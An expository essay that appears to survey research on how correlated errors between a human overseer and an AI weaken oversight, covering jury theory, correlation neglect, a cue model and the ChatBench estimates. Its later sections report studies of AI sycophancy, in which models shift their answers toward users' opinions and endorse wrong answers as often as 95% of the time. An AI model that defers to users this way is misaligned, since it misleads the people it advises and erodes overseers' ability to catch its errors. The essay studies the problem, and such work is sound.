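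Usually either the user or the AI follows the other, rather than both following a third party. By Karge's equations, a follower's vote then correlates with an equally accurate leader's at π, the probability of copying, rather than π², because only one of them has to copy. If the AI copies the user 40% of the time, their errors correlate at 0.4. If both instead copy the same textbook, and all three are equally accurate, each must copy it 63% of the time to produce that correlation.

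The user is the opinion leader when the AI adapts to her stated view, and the AI is the leader when an overseer adopts its output. Dietrich and Spiekermann's conditions for independence require that no opinion causes another. Neither case meets this requirement, but the invented figures below illustrate how the consequences differ. On their own, the user is wrong on 30 claims in 100 and the AI on 20, and their errors are independent. In the other columns, one of them copies the other's opinion half the time.

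| Of 100 claims | Neither follows | AI follows user | User follows AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 18 | 13 |
| User right, AI wrong | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Correction rate | 70% | 28% | 35% |
| Correlation of errors | 0 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

When an AI follows a less accurate user, it makes more errors, and she can't catch the extra ones because they are her own. An overseer who follows a more accurate AI raises her own accuracy from 70% to 75%, but she then catches 7 of its errors instead of 14. Measuring only her accuracy would show that the AI has improved her judgement, but not that she has become a worse check on it.

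### The effective number of votes

Jury theorists usually study votes that are either right or wrong. Forecasters, who work with numerical estimates, similarly ask how many independent experts would be as informative as a given group of correlated ones.

Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each with variance σ², and every pair of errors correlates at ρ. The variance of their average is

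σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

Independent experts would have an average with variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this result and called the upper bounds it implies "remarkably low". As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.4, two votes count as 1.43 independent votes, three as 1.67, nine as 2.14, and a million as just under 2.5. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, write that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to the errors of nine language models and found that their votes counted as about two independent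 ones.

The ρ in Clemen and Winkler's formula is the correlation between experts' errors. Published correlations are often between experts' judgements, which are higher when the experts are competent because they track the same events. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Putting 0.9 into the formula would suggest that a second economist adds about a twentieth of a vote, but the economists' errors might correlate much less than their forecasts do.

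Broomell and Budescu also model where the correlation between judgements comes from. In their model, each expert's judgement is a weighted average of the available cues plus some random error. Experts' judgements correlate more when they weight the cues similarly, but the correlation among the cues themselves is central. If the cues are strongly correlated, two experts who rely on different ones will still tend to agree. So the reviewer may gain little independence by reading a manuscript's tables while the AI reads its text, since both come from the same measurements. Random error makes an expert's judgements less correlated with everyone else's, so a low correlation alone is not enough reason to value an adviser, who may simply be careless.

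The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to averages, and a majority vote can be more accurate than it implies. If jurors are right 80% of the time and each copies an equally good leader 30% of the time, their votes correlate at 0.09, which caps the effective number at 11. Eleven independent jurors would reach the right verdict about 99% of the time. But the accuracy of a jury of these followers approaches 100% as the jury grows, because on average 56% of them vote correctly even when the leader is wrong. In the mixture of easy and hard problems, by contrast, the jury's accuracy could never exceed 90%. The effective number of votes is a useful summary of how much information a correlated panel holds, but converting it into the accuracy of a verdict requires knowing what causes the correlation.

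### Why a pair is not a small jury

Two voters form a majority only when they agree. If they settle disagreements by coin toss, their accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies, so the reviewer and her AI would be right 75% of the time, less often than the AI alone. Weighting the votes wouldn't make the pair more accurate than the AI alone either. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives the best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability *p* as log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That is 1.39 for the AI and 0.85 for the reviewer, so her vote would never change the outcome.

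An overseer is useful insofar as she catches the AI's errors, so the important quantity is how often she is wrong about the same claims as the AI.

To derive it, score each party 1 on a claim it gets wrong and 0 on a claim it gets right. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so the average of the product is the probability of a joint error. Subtracting the product of the two error rates, *e*_H for the human and *e*_A for the AI, gives the covariance. The error correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*e*_H(1 − *e*_H)) and √(*e*_A(1 − *e*_A)). Rearranging gives

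P(both wrong) = *e*_H·*e*_A + φ·√(*e*_H(1 − *e*_H)·*e*_A(1 − *e*_A))

In a hypothetical example, the reviewer is wrong on 30% of claims and the AI on 20%. If φ is 0, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of claims. If φ is 0.4, the joint error rate rises by 0.4 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 7.3 percentage points, to 13.3%. The correction rate, 1 − P(both wrong)/*e*_A, therefore falls from 70% to 33%.

The overseer has lost more than half of her value as a check, although neither party has become less accurate. An independent overseer with a correction rate of 33% would have to be wrong on two claims out of three. The loss looks smaller when measured by the effective number of votes, which falls only from 2 to 1.43.

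The correction rate is an upper limit on what she catches in practice, because she can be right and still defer to the AI. Dependence also reduces her mistaken objections, because the share of claims on which she is wrong and the AI is right falls from 24% to 17%. But this doesn't make up for the lost corrections, because the share of disputes in which she is right also falls, from 37% to 29%.

The same φ does more damage when the AI is more accurate. This table gives the correction rate of an overseer who is wrong 30% of the time, with each of three hypothetical AIs.

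| AI's error rate | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 | φ at which she catches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 52% | 33% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 70% | 43% | 15% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 70% | 30% | impossible | 0.35 |

When an AI makes few errors, the overseer may share most of them even if φ is low. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, φ can't exceed 0.35, and at that value the overseer shares every one of its errors. Suppose an old AI is wrong 20% of the time, a new one is wrong 5% of the time, and φ is 0.2 for both. The overseer would correct 52% of the old AI's errors but only 30% of the new one's, a decline that comparing φ alone would miss. Fewer errors would still get through with the new AI (3.5% of claims instead of about 10%), but the overseer would contribute less to that improvement. She therefore needs both error rates as well as φ to estimate how many errors she can catch.

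### Missing disagreement

Dependence makes people and AIs agree too often, but judging how much is too often requires a baseline. Sasahara and colleagues calculate one for a panel of independent, equally accurate advisers. They count a panel as split when at least two advisers are on each side. If *K* advisers are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the probability of a split is

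1 − *q*^(*K*−1)·(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1)·(*Kq* + *p*)

The two subtracted terms are the probability that at most one adviser is right and the probability that at most one is wrong. Splits are common even on excellent panels of independent advisers, so a split isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. With 20 such advisers, each right 90% of the time, the panel splits on about 61% of questions, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

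When advisers split on fewer questions than independent advisers would, their answers may be correlated. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a dissent deficit. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time should split on about 95% of questions. The researchers simulated panels in which a hidden score determined whether each adviser was right. The split rate fell to 82.5% when the scores correlated at 0.2 and to 63% at 0.5.

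These split rates match those of independent panels with about 9.4 and 6.6 members. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives much lower numbers for the same simulated panels. Correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 between the hidden scores produce error correlations of about 0.12 and 0.32, which give 5.5 and 2.7 effective votes. The split rate therefore seems rather insensitive, and a small dissent deficit can accompany a large loss of information.

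The loss is clearer when the advisers are unanimous. If they are independent, each additional vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 7/3, and all 14 are wrong together on about one question in 20 million. In the simulations, they are wrong together on roughly one in 2,000 when their scores correlate at 0.2, and roughly one in 66 when they correlate at 0.5. Correlated advisers are also unanimously right more often, so the useful figure is how often a unanimous panel is right. Although the user sees 14 identical verdicts in both cases, a unanimous panel is right 99.999% of the time if the advisers are independent and about 93% of the time if their scores correlate at 0.5, the same as three independent advisers who agree.

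Advisers can show a dissent deficit without being dependent. They rarely split on easy questions, and one weak adviser among strong ones tends to dissent alone, which doesn't count as a split. Sasahara and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting for difficulty and unequal accuracy first. Dependence can also increase splits. In one of their examples, four advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.37, but they split on 40% of questions, compared with 26% under independence. The researchers have tested the measure only on simulated panels.

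When a human and an AI judge true-or-false claims, they disagree whenever one is wrong and the other is right, so their disagreement rate is exactly *e*_H + *e*_A − 2·P(both wrong), where *e*_H and *e*_A are their error rates. At fixed error rates, each additional shared error therefore means two fewer disagreements. With error rates of 30% and 20%, they disagree on 38% of claims if their errors are independent, but on only 23% if φ is 0.4.

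Adjusting for difficulty matters less if the aim is to know how many errors an overseer can catch, because she misses a shared error whether the claim was hard for both her and the AI or one copied the other. The adjustment does matter for finding the cause, and so does the direction of influence, which can't be inferred from the disagreement rate. In the earlier example, the user and the AI disagree on 19 claims in 100 whichever one follows the other. Comparing each one's error rate with its rate when working alone shows the direction. If the AI follows the user, its error rate rises from 20% towards 30%, and if the user follows the AI, hers falls from 30% towards 20%.

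## Models of a person combining her evidence with an AI's

The error correlation φ treats every verdict as either right or wrong, but in a conversation the person and the AI also have degrees of confidence. A person who hears that the AI is fairly sure has to decide how far to revise her own view, which should depend on how much of the AI's evidence she already had.

### The cue model

Kong and colleagues start with a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and a pool of cues that bear on it. Each cue is a noisy measurement whose average is higher if the claim is true. The cues are independent given whether the claim is true. The person and the AI each get some of the cues, and the overlap λ is again the share of the AI's cues that she also has.

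Each party multiplies together the likelihood ratios of its own cues or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. The totals, ℓ_H for the human and ℓ_A for the AI, are the log-odds that each would give the claim alone. A party's capability τ is the number of cues it has times the informativeness of a single cue. If the claim is true, the party's log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean τ and variance 2τ. If it is false, the mean is −τ. A party that accepts the claim whenever its log-odds are positive is therefore right with probability

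Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A capability of 0.4 gives an accuracy of 67%, a capability of 1 gives 76%, and a capability of 2 gives 84%.

λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has, so a low λ doesn't mean that the two judgements are nearly independent. Suppose the reviewer has 100 cues and the AI has 400, including 80 of hers. Then λ is only 0.2, but the AI has 80% of her evidence. In general, the AI has a share λτ_A/τ_H of her evidence. Kong and colleagues prove that if an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, λ stays, on average, equal to the fraction of the pool that the person has. But the share of her evidence that the AI has keeps rising until she has nothing to add.

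When an overseer and an AI rely on the same cues, they tend to make the same errors, which limits how many of the AI's errors she can catch. If each is right 76% of the time and half of their cues are the same, the correlation between their errors (φ) is about 0.31 in the model. She is then right in 53% of the cases where the AI is wrong, compared with 76% if they shared no cues.

The most accurate way to combine the two totals is to accept the claim when w_H·ℓ_H + w_A·ℓ_A is positive, with weights

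w_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

w_A = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

If the evidence doesn't overlap, both weights are 1, and the person follows the ordinary rule of multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. If the person and the AI are equally capable, both weights are 1/(1 + λ), so the person shrinks the sum to correct for counting the shared evidence twice.

Kong and colleagues describe a real person with two more numbers, awareness and trust. Awareness runs from 0 to 1, and the person uses the formulas with λ multiplied by her awareness. Trust multiplies the weight she gives the AI, so with a trust of 1 she takes its confidence at face value. Someone with no awareness of the overlap computes ℓ_H + trust × ℓ_A however large the overlap is, which is correlation neglect.

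### Correlation neglect in the laboratory

The main experimental evidence for this behaviour doesn't involve AI. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that many people count the same information twice when it reaches them through several sources. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers each produced an independent, noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each averaging that estimate with one other computer's.

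In Enke and Zimmermann's example round, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. These participants knew how the reports worked, so they could recover the original numbers and average them to get 7.75. Anyone who averaged the four displayed numbers would get 9.88, which is too high because all four include computer A's 12.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 is the rational answer and 1 is complete neglect. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other group. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference (0.65), and participants didn't improve over ten rounds. When the researchers fitted a model with two types of participant, about 17% were close to rational and the rest had an average score of 0.79.

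The participants could mostly do the arithmetic the task required. In a simpler version of the task, the median error fell to zero, and drawing people's attention to the correlation had large effects. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) found a similar error in investment decisions, where participants treated correlated assets as uncorrelated.

An AI user has a harder task than these participants, because nobody tells her which of the AI's sources she has already consulted. She will probably neglect the overlap at least as much, although she may trust an AI more or less than she would trust a computer in an experiment.

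### What neglect costs

In the first case, the reviewer and the AI each have a capability of 1, so each is right 76% of the time. The table shows her accuracy with the best weights. It also covers a claim that each of them is separately 70% sure is true, and shows how confident she should be and how confident she will be if she neglects the overlap.

| Overlap λ | Accuracy with the best weights | Correct confidence when both are 70% sure | Her confidence if she neglects the overlap |
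|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| 1 | 76% | 70% | 84% |

Neglect doesn't make her decisions less accurate here. The best weights are equal to each other, and so are hers, so her sum always has the right sign and she makes the same decisions as an ideal reasoner. But the sum is too large. At λ = 1, the AI has exactly her evidence, so its agreement should leave her at 70%, but she multiplies the odds 7:3 by 7:3 and ends at 84%.

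Overconfidence starts to reduce accuracy when true and false claims are not equally common. Suppose only 20% of claims of some kind are true, and she and the AI read the same passage, which has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of one such claim. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:4 by 3 gives 3:4, a probability of 43%, so she should reject the claim. If she counts the passage twice, she gets 9:4, or 69%, and accepts it. Kong and colleagues prove that if neglect makes the pair no better than the person or the AI alone at even odds, it does so at all other starting odds too.

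In the second case, the AI is weaker and mostly redundant. The reviewer has 100 cues and a capability of 1. The AI has 40 cues, of which 36 are hers, so its capability is 0.4 and λ is 0.9. She adds the AI's confidence to her own without discounting it, which counts the 36 shared cues twice and her other 64 and the AI's 4 new ones once. All 104 cues are equally informative, so they should count equally. Counting the shared cues twice also doubles the effect of any errors in them. She ends up as accurate as someone who weights about 92 cues equally, so her accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.2% even though the AI has given her new and valid evidence.

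The best weight for her to give the AI's total would be only 0.15, and using it would raise her accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If she knew which of her cues the AI had used, she could subtract them from its total and count each of the 104 cues once, which would make her right 76.5% of the time. In the first case, at λ = 0.5, the same knowledge would raise her accuracy from 79% to 81%. An AI that lists its evidence is therefore more useful than one that gives only a verdict and a confidence level, even if the user knows exactly how large the overlap is.

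The loss of accuracy in the second case is small and can't get much larger under the same assumptions. At full trust and even starting odds, an AI with no new cues can waste at most a ninth of a person's capability, which lowers her accuracy by no more than about 1.4 percentage points. The false confidence in the first case is probably more serious, because a reviewer who is 84% sure may stop checking a claim that she would have investigated further at 70%.

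### Three regions

Kong and colleagues compare the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the person assisted by the AI. They call it complementarity when the assisted person does best, impairment when the unaided person does best, and automation when the AI does best alone. For a person who completely neglects the overlap, with trust β and even starting odds, two thresholds separate the regions:

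τ_aug = τ_H(β + 2λ − 2) / β

τ_auto = τ_H[2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

An AI whose capability is below τ_aug makes the person less accurate. If τ_aug is zero or negative, no AI is weak enough to make her less accurate. An AI whose capability is above τ_auto is more accurate alone than she is with its help.

The table converts these thresholds into accuracies for a person who is right 76% of the time on her own. It compares full trust with a trust of 0.285, an estimate from real users.

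| Overlap λ | Full trust: AI harms her if its accuracy is below | Full trust: AI is better alone above | Trust 0.285: AI harms her if its accuracy is below | Trust 0.285: AI is better alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | 86% | never | 80% |
| 0.5 | never | 82% | never | 79% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 79% | never | 77% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 77% | 65% | 76.4% |

As the overlap grows, the range in which the pair does best shrinks from both ends, and it disappears at λ = 1. In the impairment region, a better AI can make her less accurate. At λ = 0.9 and full trust, replacing an AI that is right 59% of the time with one that is right 65% lowers her accuracy from 75.4% to 75.1%, because the better AI gives her more evidence to count twice.

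The automation region exists because the person neglects the overlap between her cues and the AI's. If she used the best weights, she would never be less accurate than the AI alone, and she would be more accurate unless the AI already had all her cues. Instead, she gives her own total full weight even when a strong AI has already counted most of it. Past a certain point, this double counting reduces her accuracy more than her few extra cues increase it.

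Low trust protects a person who double-counts because it reduces the weight of the repeated evidence. In the example with 40 AI cues, a trust of 0.285 gives the shared cues a weight of 1.285 instead of 2, and her accuracy is slightly higher than it would be without the AI. A trust of about 0.16 would lead her to the same decisions as the best weights, even though she still wouldn't know that the evidence overlapped.

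The ideal trust for someone who completely neglects the overlap is τ_H(1 − λ)/(τ_H − λτ_A), the ratio of the two best weights. This is below 1 if the AI is less capable than she is and above 1 if it is more capable. If the AI is twice as capable as she is and the overlap is 0.3, she should give its total 1.75 times the weight of her own. Distrust therefore helps when an adviser is weak and redundant, but reduces accuracy when the adviser is strong. A user who benefited from distrusting early chatbots may now be less accurate because she still does so.

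Neglect does more harm in the same group's earlier model, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. There, the person estimates a quantity and her loss is the square of her error, so overshooting hurts her even when she is on the right side. The benefit of assistance is the value an ideal reasoner would get from the AI's information, minus a penalty for how far the person's estimate departs from the ideal one. At full trust, both models have the same condition for a sufficiently weak AI to do harm, which is an overlap above one half. But in the earlier model, complementarity disappears at an overlap below 1, and the threshold depends on how much the person knows compared with what everyone knew at the start.

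If the initial knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence are equally precise and λ is 0.9, her average squared error alone is 0.50 in suitable units. The AI's information could reduce this error by 0.013, but misusing the information adds 0.046, so she ends at 0.53. In the yes-or-no model, the accuracy of two equally capable parties with the same overlap still rises slightly, from 76.0% to 76.6%. Whether a person should consult a redundant AI may therefore depend on whether she needs a yes-or-no decision or a numerical estimate.

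The February framework also includes a case in which two independent opinions together are far more informative than either alone. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases while wrongly flagging 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If they judge independently, two flags raise it to 83%. But if both always reach the same verdict because they are reading the same scan, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag, and a doctor who neglected the overlap would treat many healthy patients.

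### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench, a 2025 dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker was randomly paired with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then consulted the AI and gave a final answer. The researchers kept the 2,199 pairs of answers in which the AI recommended a definite option.

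The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% of the time with an AI. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, less than GPT-4o's 88.4% alone, so the pair was in the automation region. With Llama they reached 79.5%, too close to Llama's 78.7% alone to tell which was better. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how people and AI perform together now.

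The estimate of trust is 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would. A second method gives 0.254. If there were no overlap, workers with a trust of 0.285 would treat advice that justified odds of 199:1 as though it justified odds of about 4.5:1.

Some of this apparent distrust may arise because workers didn't know how reliable the AI was on each question. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered the same question correctly in up to 50 attempts, but workers saw only one conversation. A worker who trusted GPT-4o exactly as much as its general accuracy warranted would still seem to underweight it on questions it always got right.

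To see what better-calibrated trust could achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for settling disagreements. It chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers chose it in 70%, and the rule raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. The workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong, whereas the rule used only their confidence and Llama's record.

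The overlap estimates are 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama. If both AIs had drawn their cues at random from the same pool, the two figures should have been about equal. Overlap also varied by subject: it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and almost zero in moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues suggest that people and AIs use the same procedures in mathematics but reason about morals in more individual ways.

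These low figures are compatible with a lot of shared evidence, because both AIs were much more capable than the workers. Together with the paper's estimates of capability, the figures imply that GPT-4o had over a third of a typical worker's evidence and Llama had about half. This calculation is rough because the capability and overlap estimates use different measures of what the workers knew.

The overlap figures should be treated with caution. They come from comparing how well workers in general and the AI did on each question, so they show whether the two tended to find the same questions hard, not how much one worker had in common with her AI. The researchers also had to cap the AI's accuracy at 99.5%, because a perfect record would give infinite log-odds, and about 62% of observations were at the upper or lower limit. The estimate divides a covariance by the variance of the AI's log-odds,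 so stretching the log-odds scale lowers the estimate. Some of the difference between the GPT-4o and Llama figures could reflect how often each model reached the cap.

The other estimation method, which infers overlap from the workers' behaviour, gives much higher figures and reverses their order, with 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama. The estimates of awareness also differ, at 0.315 under this method and 1 under the direct one. Kong and colleagues reject the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely, but accept that the data can't show how much of it they noticed. ChatBench is therefore fairly good evidence that these workers gave the AI too little weight, but it doesn't establish how much they double-counted.

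### When the person doesn't know how good the AI is

To choose the best weights, the person must know the AI's capability as well as the overlap. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who makes numerical forecasts and knows how accurate they are. She can ask the AI for as many forecasts as she likes and see how they relate to hers. But outcomes are expensive to observe, so she doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. A scientist deciding which experiments to run might be in this position.

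The person wants a rule for using the AI's forecast that is sure to reduce her expected squared error, whichever of the possibilities she considers is true. Byun and Wilder's rule removes the part of the AI's forecast that her own forecast predicts, then adds a small multiple of the remainder to her forecast. The rule helps if the remainder points towards the truth.

They prove that two conditions are enough. The covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth must be at least some positive minimum, and the AI's errors must be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If the errors are negatively correlated, the AI tends to be too low when she is too high, so the remainder moves her estimate back toward the truth. If they are positively correlated, the AI tends to repeat her mistake, and the remainder may contain no correction.

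She can be guaranteed a gain even if her errors and the AI's are somewhat positively correlated. This is possible exactly when the largest error covariance she considers possible is smaller than the AI's minimum covariance with the truth, multiplied by the share of the variance in her forecasts that is error. If 30% of that variance is error, the limit is 0.3 times the AI's minimum covariance with the truth, and if 10% is error, it is 0.1 times. A more accurate forecaster can therefore tolerate less shared error. If she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth and to hers, she could gain from any new information in them, however correlated the errors were.

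Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.216. They tried several prompts intended to make the models' errors differ from people's, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

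That one success came from asking for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, which changed the correlation to −0.338. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, with mean squared error rising from 0.029 to 0.035, but they improved the human forecasts more when the two were combined. The calibrated human forecasts had an error of 0.00524 alone, 0.00510 when combined with the ordinary AI forecasts, and 0.00490 when combined with the contrarian ones. The gain from using the contrarian forecasts is small, but choosing the AI forecasts that were most accurate on their own would have missed it.

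The ForecastBench correlation may overstate how much people and models have in common. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two cautious forecasters will have highly correlated errors on yes-or-no questions even if they share no evidence. Suppose each independently picks a random probability between 40% and 60% for every question, and half the events happen. Both forecasts will be far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99. Errors on such questions can therefore be highly correlated because the events were hard to predict, even if the AI wasn't repeating what people already thought.

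The cue model can't represent a negative correlation between the person's errors and the AI's, because the two can't share fewer than zero cues. The best case in this model is an AI that shares none of the person's cues.

### An AI that hears her view first

In the cue model and the February framework, the overlap is fixed before the conversation starts, and the AI's message reflects only its own evidence. This no longer holds if the AI takes account of the user's view, even if it does so correctly. Suppose the AI has as many cues as the reviewer and shares none with her. If it combines her stated confidence with its own evidence, half of the evidence behind its reply is hers, so the reply's λ is 0.5 instead of 0. She will be right 84% of the time if she adopts the reply unchanged. If she adds it to her own evidence, she will be right 83% of the time and will be too confident.

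No value of λ describes a sycophantic AI, because its stated confidence doesn't measure any body of evidence. Suppose the reviewer is 70% sure of a claim and the AI's independent evidence counts 4 to 1 against it. Together they should be 37% sure. If the AI gives her opinion twice its proper weight, it will reply that the claim is 58% likely, which she will hear as agreement. If she then treats this reply as independent evidence, she will become 76% sure.

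The ChatBench estimates would not detect the AI moving towards an answer that a worker had typed into the chat. The AI's score on each question comes from its blind answers, so the direct estimate of overlap would stay the same.

The models also assume that the person's evidence is her own. An overseer who reads the AI's output first may notice only the cues it mentions, in which case λ depends partly on what the AI included. The models don't allow for learning either. A user who kept finding that the AI shared her mistakes might eventually discount its agreement, but the February framework leaves such repeated interaction to future work.

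## Tests on models: following the user and sharing errors

To measure how far an AI follows its users, researchers usually ask it the same question with and without a user's view in the prompt, then compare the answers. They write the user's part themselves, so they can run thousands of comparisons without recruiting anyone. However, a changed answer doesn't always show sycophancy, because a user's opinion can be real evidence. If a user is right 70% of the time, an AI undecided between two answers should raise its confidence in the user's answer from 50% to 70%.

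### Telling deference from evidence

Atwell and colleagues add a control for this problem in the May 2026 revision of BASIL. A language model estimates the probability of the same outcome from three prompts: one with no opinion, one with the opinion of a third party with a common first name, and one with the same opinion introduced by "I believe". The model knows no more about the user than about the third party, so the two opinions should be about equally strong evidence. If the user's opinion shifts the estimate more, the extra shift is probably sycophancy.

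The questions are about how an unfinished conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a given country would find a behaviour acceptable. Many have no agreed answer, but this doesn't matter because the test compares the model's estimates only with one another.

With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the user's opinion multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 1.5. A third party's opinion multiplied them by about 1.4, so only a factor of 1.08 was specific to the user. A test without the third-party condition would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted less in total, by a factor of 1.16, and a little under half of that shift was specific to the user. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, moved slightly away from a third party's opinion, but its odds were almost 1.9 times as high when the user held the opinion as when a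 third party did.

The user-specific shift was statistically significant in all six models in the main results, but its size depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When they asked the smallest Llama model five times with some randomness, instead of once with none, its total shift fell from a factor of 3.2 to 1.7.

The control is imperfect because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a prompt that mentions only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it. Some of the movement towards third parties could therefore be sycophancy too. Outside the laboratory, the control could instead overstate sycophancy, since a user taking part in a negotiation probably knows more about it than a stranger does, and an AI would be right to give her opinion more weight.

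For someone deciding how much an AI's agreement is worth, the total shift her opinion causes matters more than the part specific to the user, because even a rational response to her opinion repeats her own evidence. Atwell and colleagues' attempt to fix the smallest Llama model shows that the user-specific part can nearly disappear while a larger total shift remains. They trained the model on those of its own answers that were most consistent with Bayes' rule. The factor specific to the user fell from 3.2 to 1.13, but the model began to follow third parties, which it hadn't done before, and the user's opinion still multiplied its odds by 2.2 in total.

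BASIL also measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of success, and rates a new piece of evidence as twice as likely if the negotiation will succeed as if it will fail. By Bayes' rule, the evidence should raise its estimate to 57%. If the estimate rises to 70% instead, the error is 13 points. If the user's optimism then raises it to 80%, the error grows to 23 points. But if the evidence had raised the estimate only to 50%, the same optimism might have brought it to the correct 57%.

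With no opinion in the prompt, the six models missed the consistent figure by 20 to 45 percentage points (root mean square). Adding the user's opinion changed this error by between −3 and +6 points overall, because larger effects in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The opinion increased the error by 3 to 21 points where a model had already gone too far towards the outcome, and reduced it by 9 to 36 points where the model hadn't gone far enough. Atwell and colleagues regard these reductions as accidental rather than a result of better reasoning.

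The increases come from cases in which the model had already overshot and the user's opinion pushed it further. Its error could only grow in these cases, so only the sizes of the increases are informative. The consistent figure also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that responded rationally to it could still appear to be making an error.

### Wrong opinions and claimed expertise

Another way to tell deference from a response to evidence is to vary how much the user seems to know. An adviser that treats opinions as evidence should shift its answer further toward a professor's opinion than toward a beginner's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested this with seven open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each four-option exam question, they told the model that the user believed a randomly chosen wrong answer.

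On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because a model that guessed at random would match the user a quarter of the time. It made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or an expert, as no model's rate of agreement changed by more than 4.4%.

These figures limit how much evidence agreement from such a model could provide. Suppose the reviewer's AI endorses 63.7% of her wrong opinions. Even if it endorsed all her right ones, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.637, or 1.57, and would raise her confidence from 70% to 79%. With the most compliant of the seven models, her confidence would rise to at most 71%. The true values are probably lower, but Wang and colleagues' experiment can't provide them because its users were never right.

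The models didn't respond to users' stated expertise, which suggests that they weren't treating the opinion as evidence. It also means that they are as likely to repeat an expert's mistake as a beginner's. They might still have responded to signs of knowledge in what a user wrote, but Wang and colleagues' users only described themselves and gave no reasons for their answers.

The researchers also looked at how the opinion takes effect inside two of the models. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the logit lens shows which answer it would give if it stopped after any one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the results with and without the opinion were similar for about the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the model came to favour the correct answer if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer if it did. With the opinion present, it never developed a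 strong preference for the correct answer. If this is typical, a model exposed to the user's opinion does not work out its blind answer and then suppress it, so a user who wants the blind answer may have to ask for it in a separate conversation.

Users who claimed different levels of expertise produced largely overlapping patterns inside the models, which fits the finding that claimed expertise did not influence the answers. But models agreed less often when the prompt said "They believe" instead of "I believe", consistent with the BASIL results.

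### Frontier models in 2026

Most of these models are small or old. Botas and colleagues tested 18 models, including the flagships of August 2026. They try to ensure that the opinion given to the model provides no evidence, whereas BASIL uses a third party to estimate how much evidence it provides.

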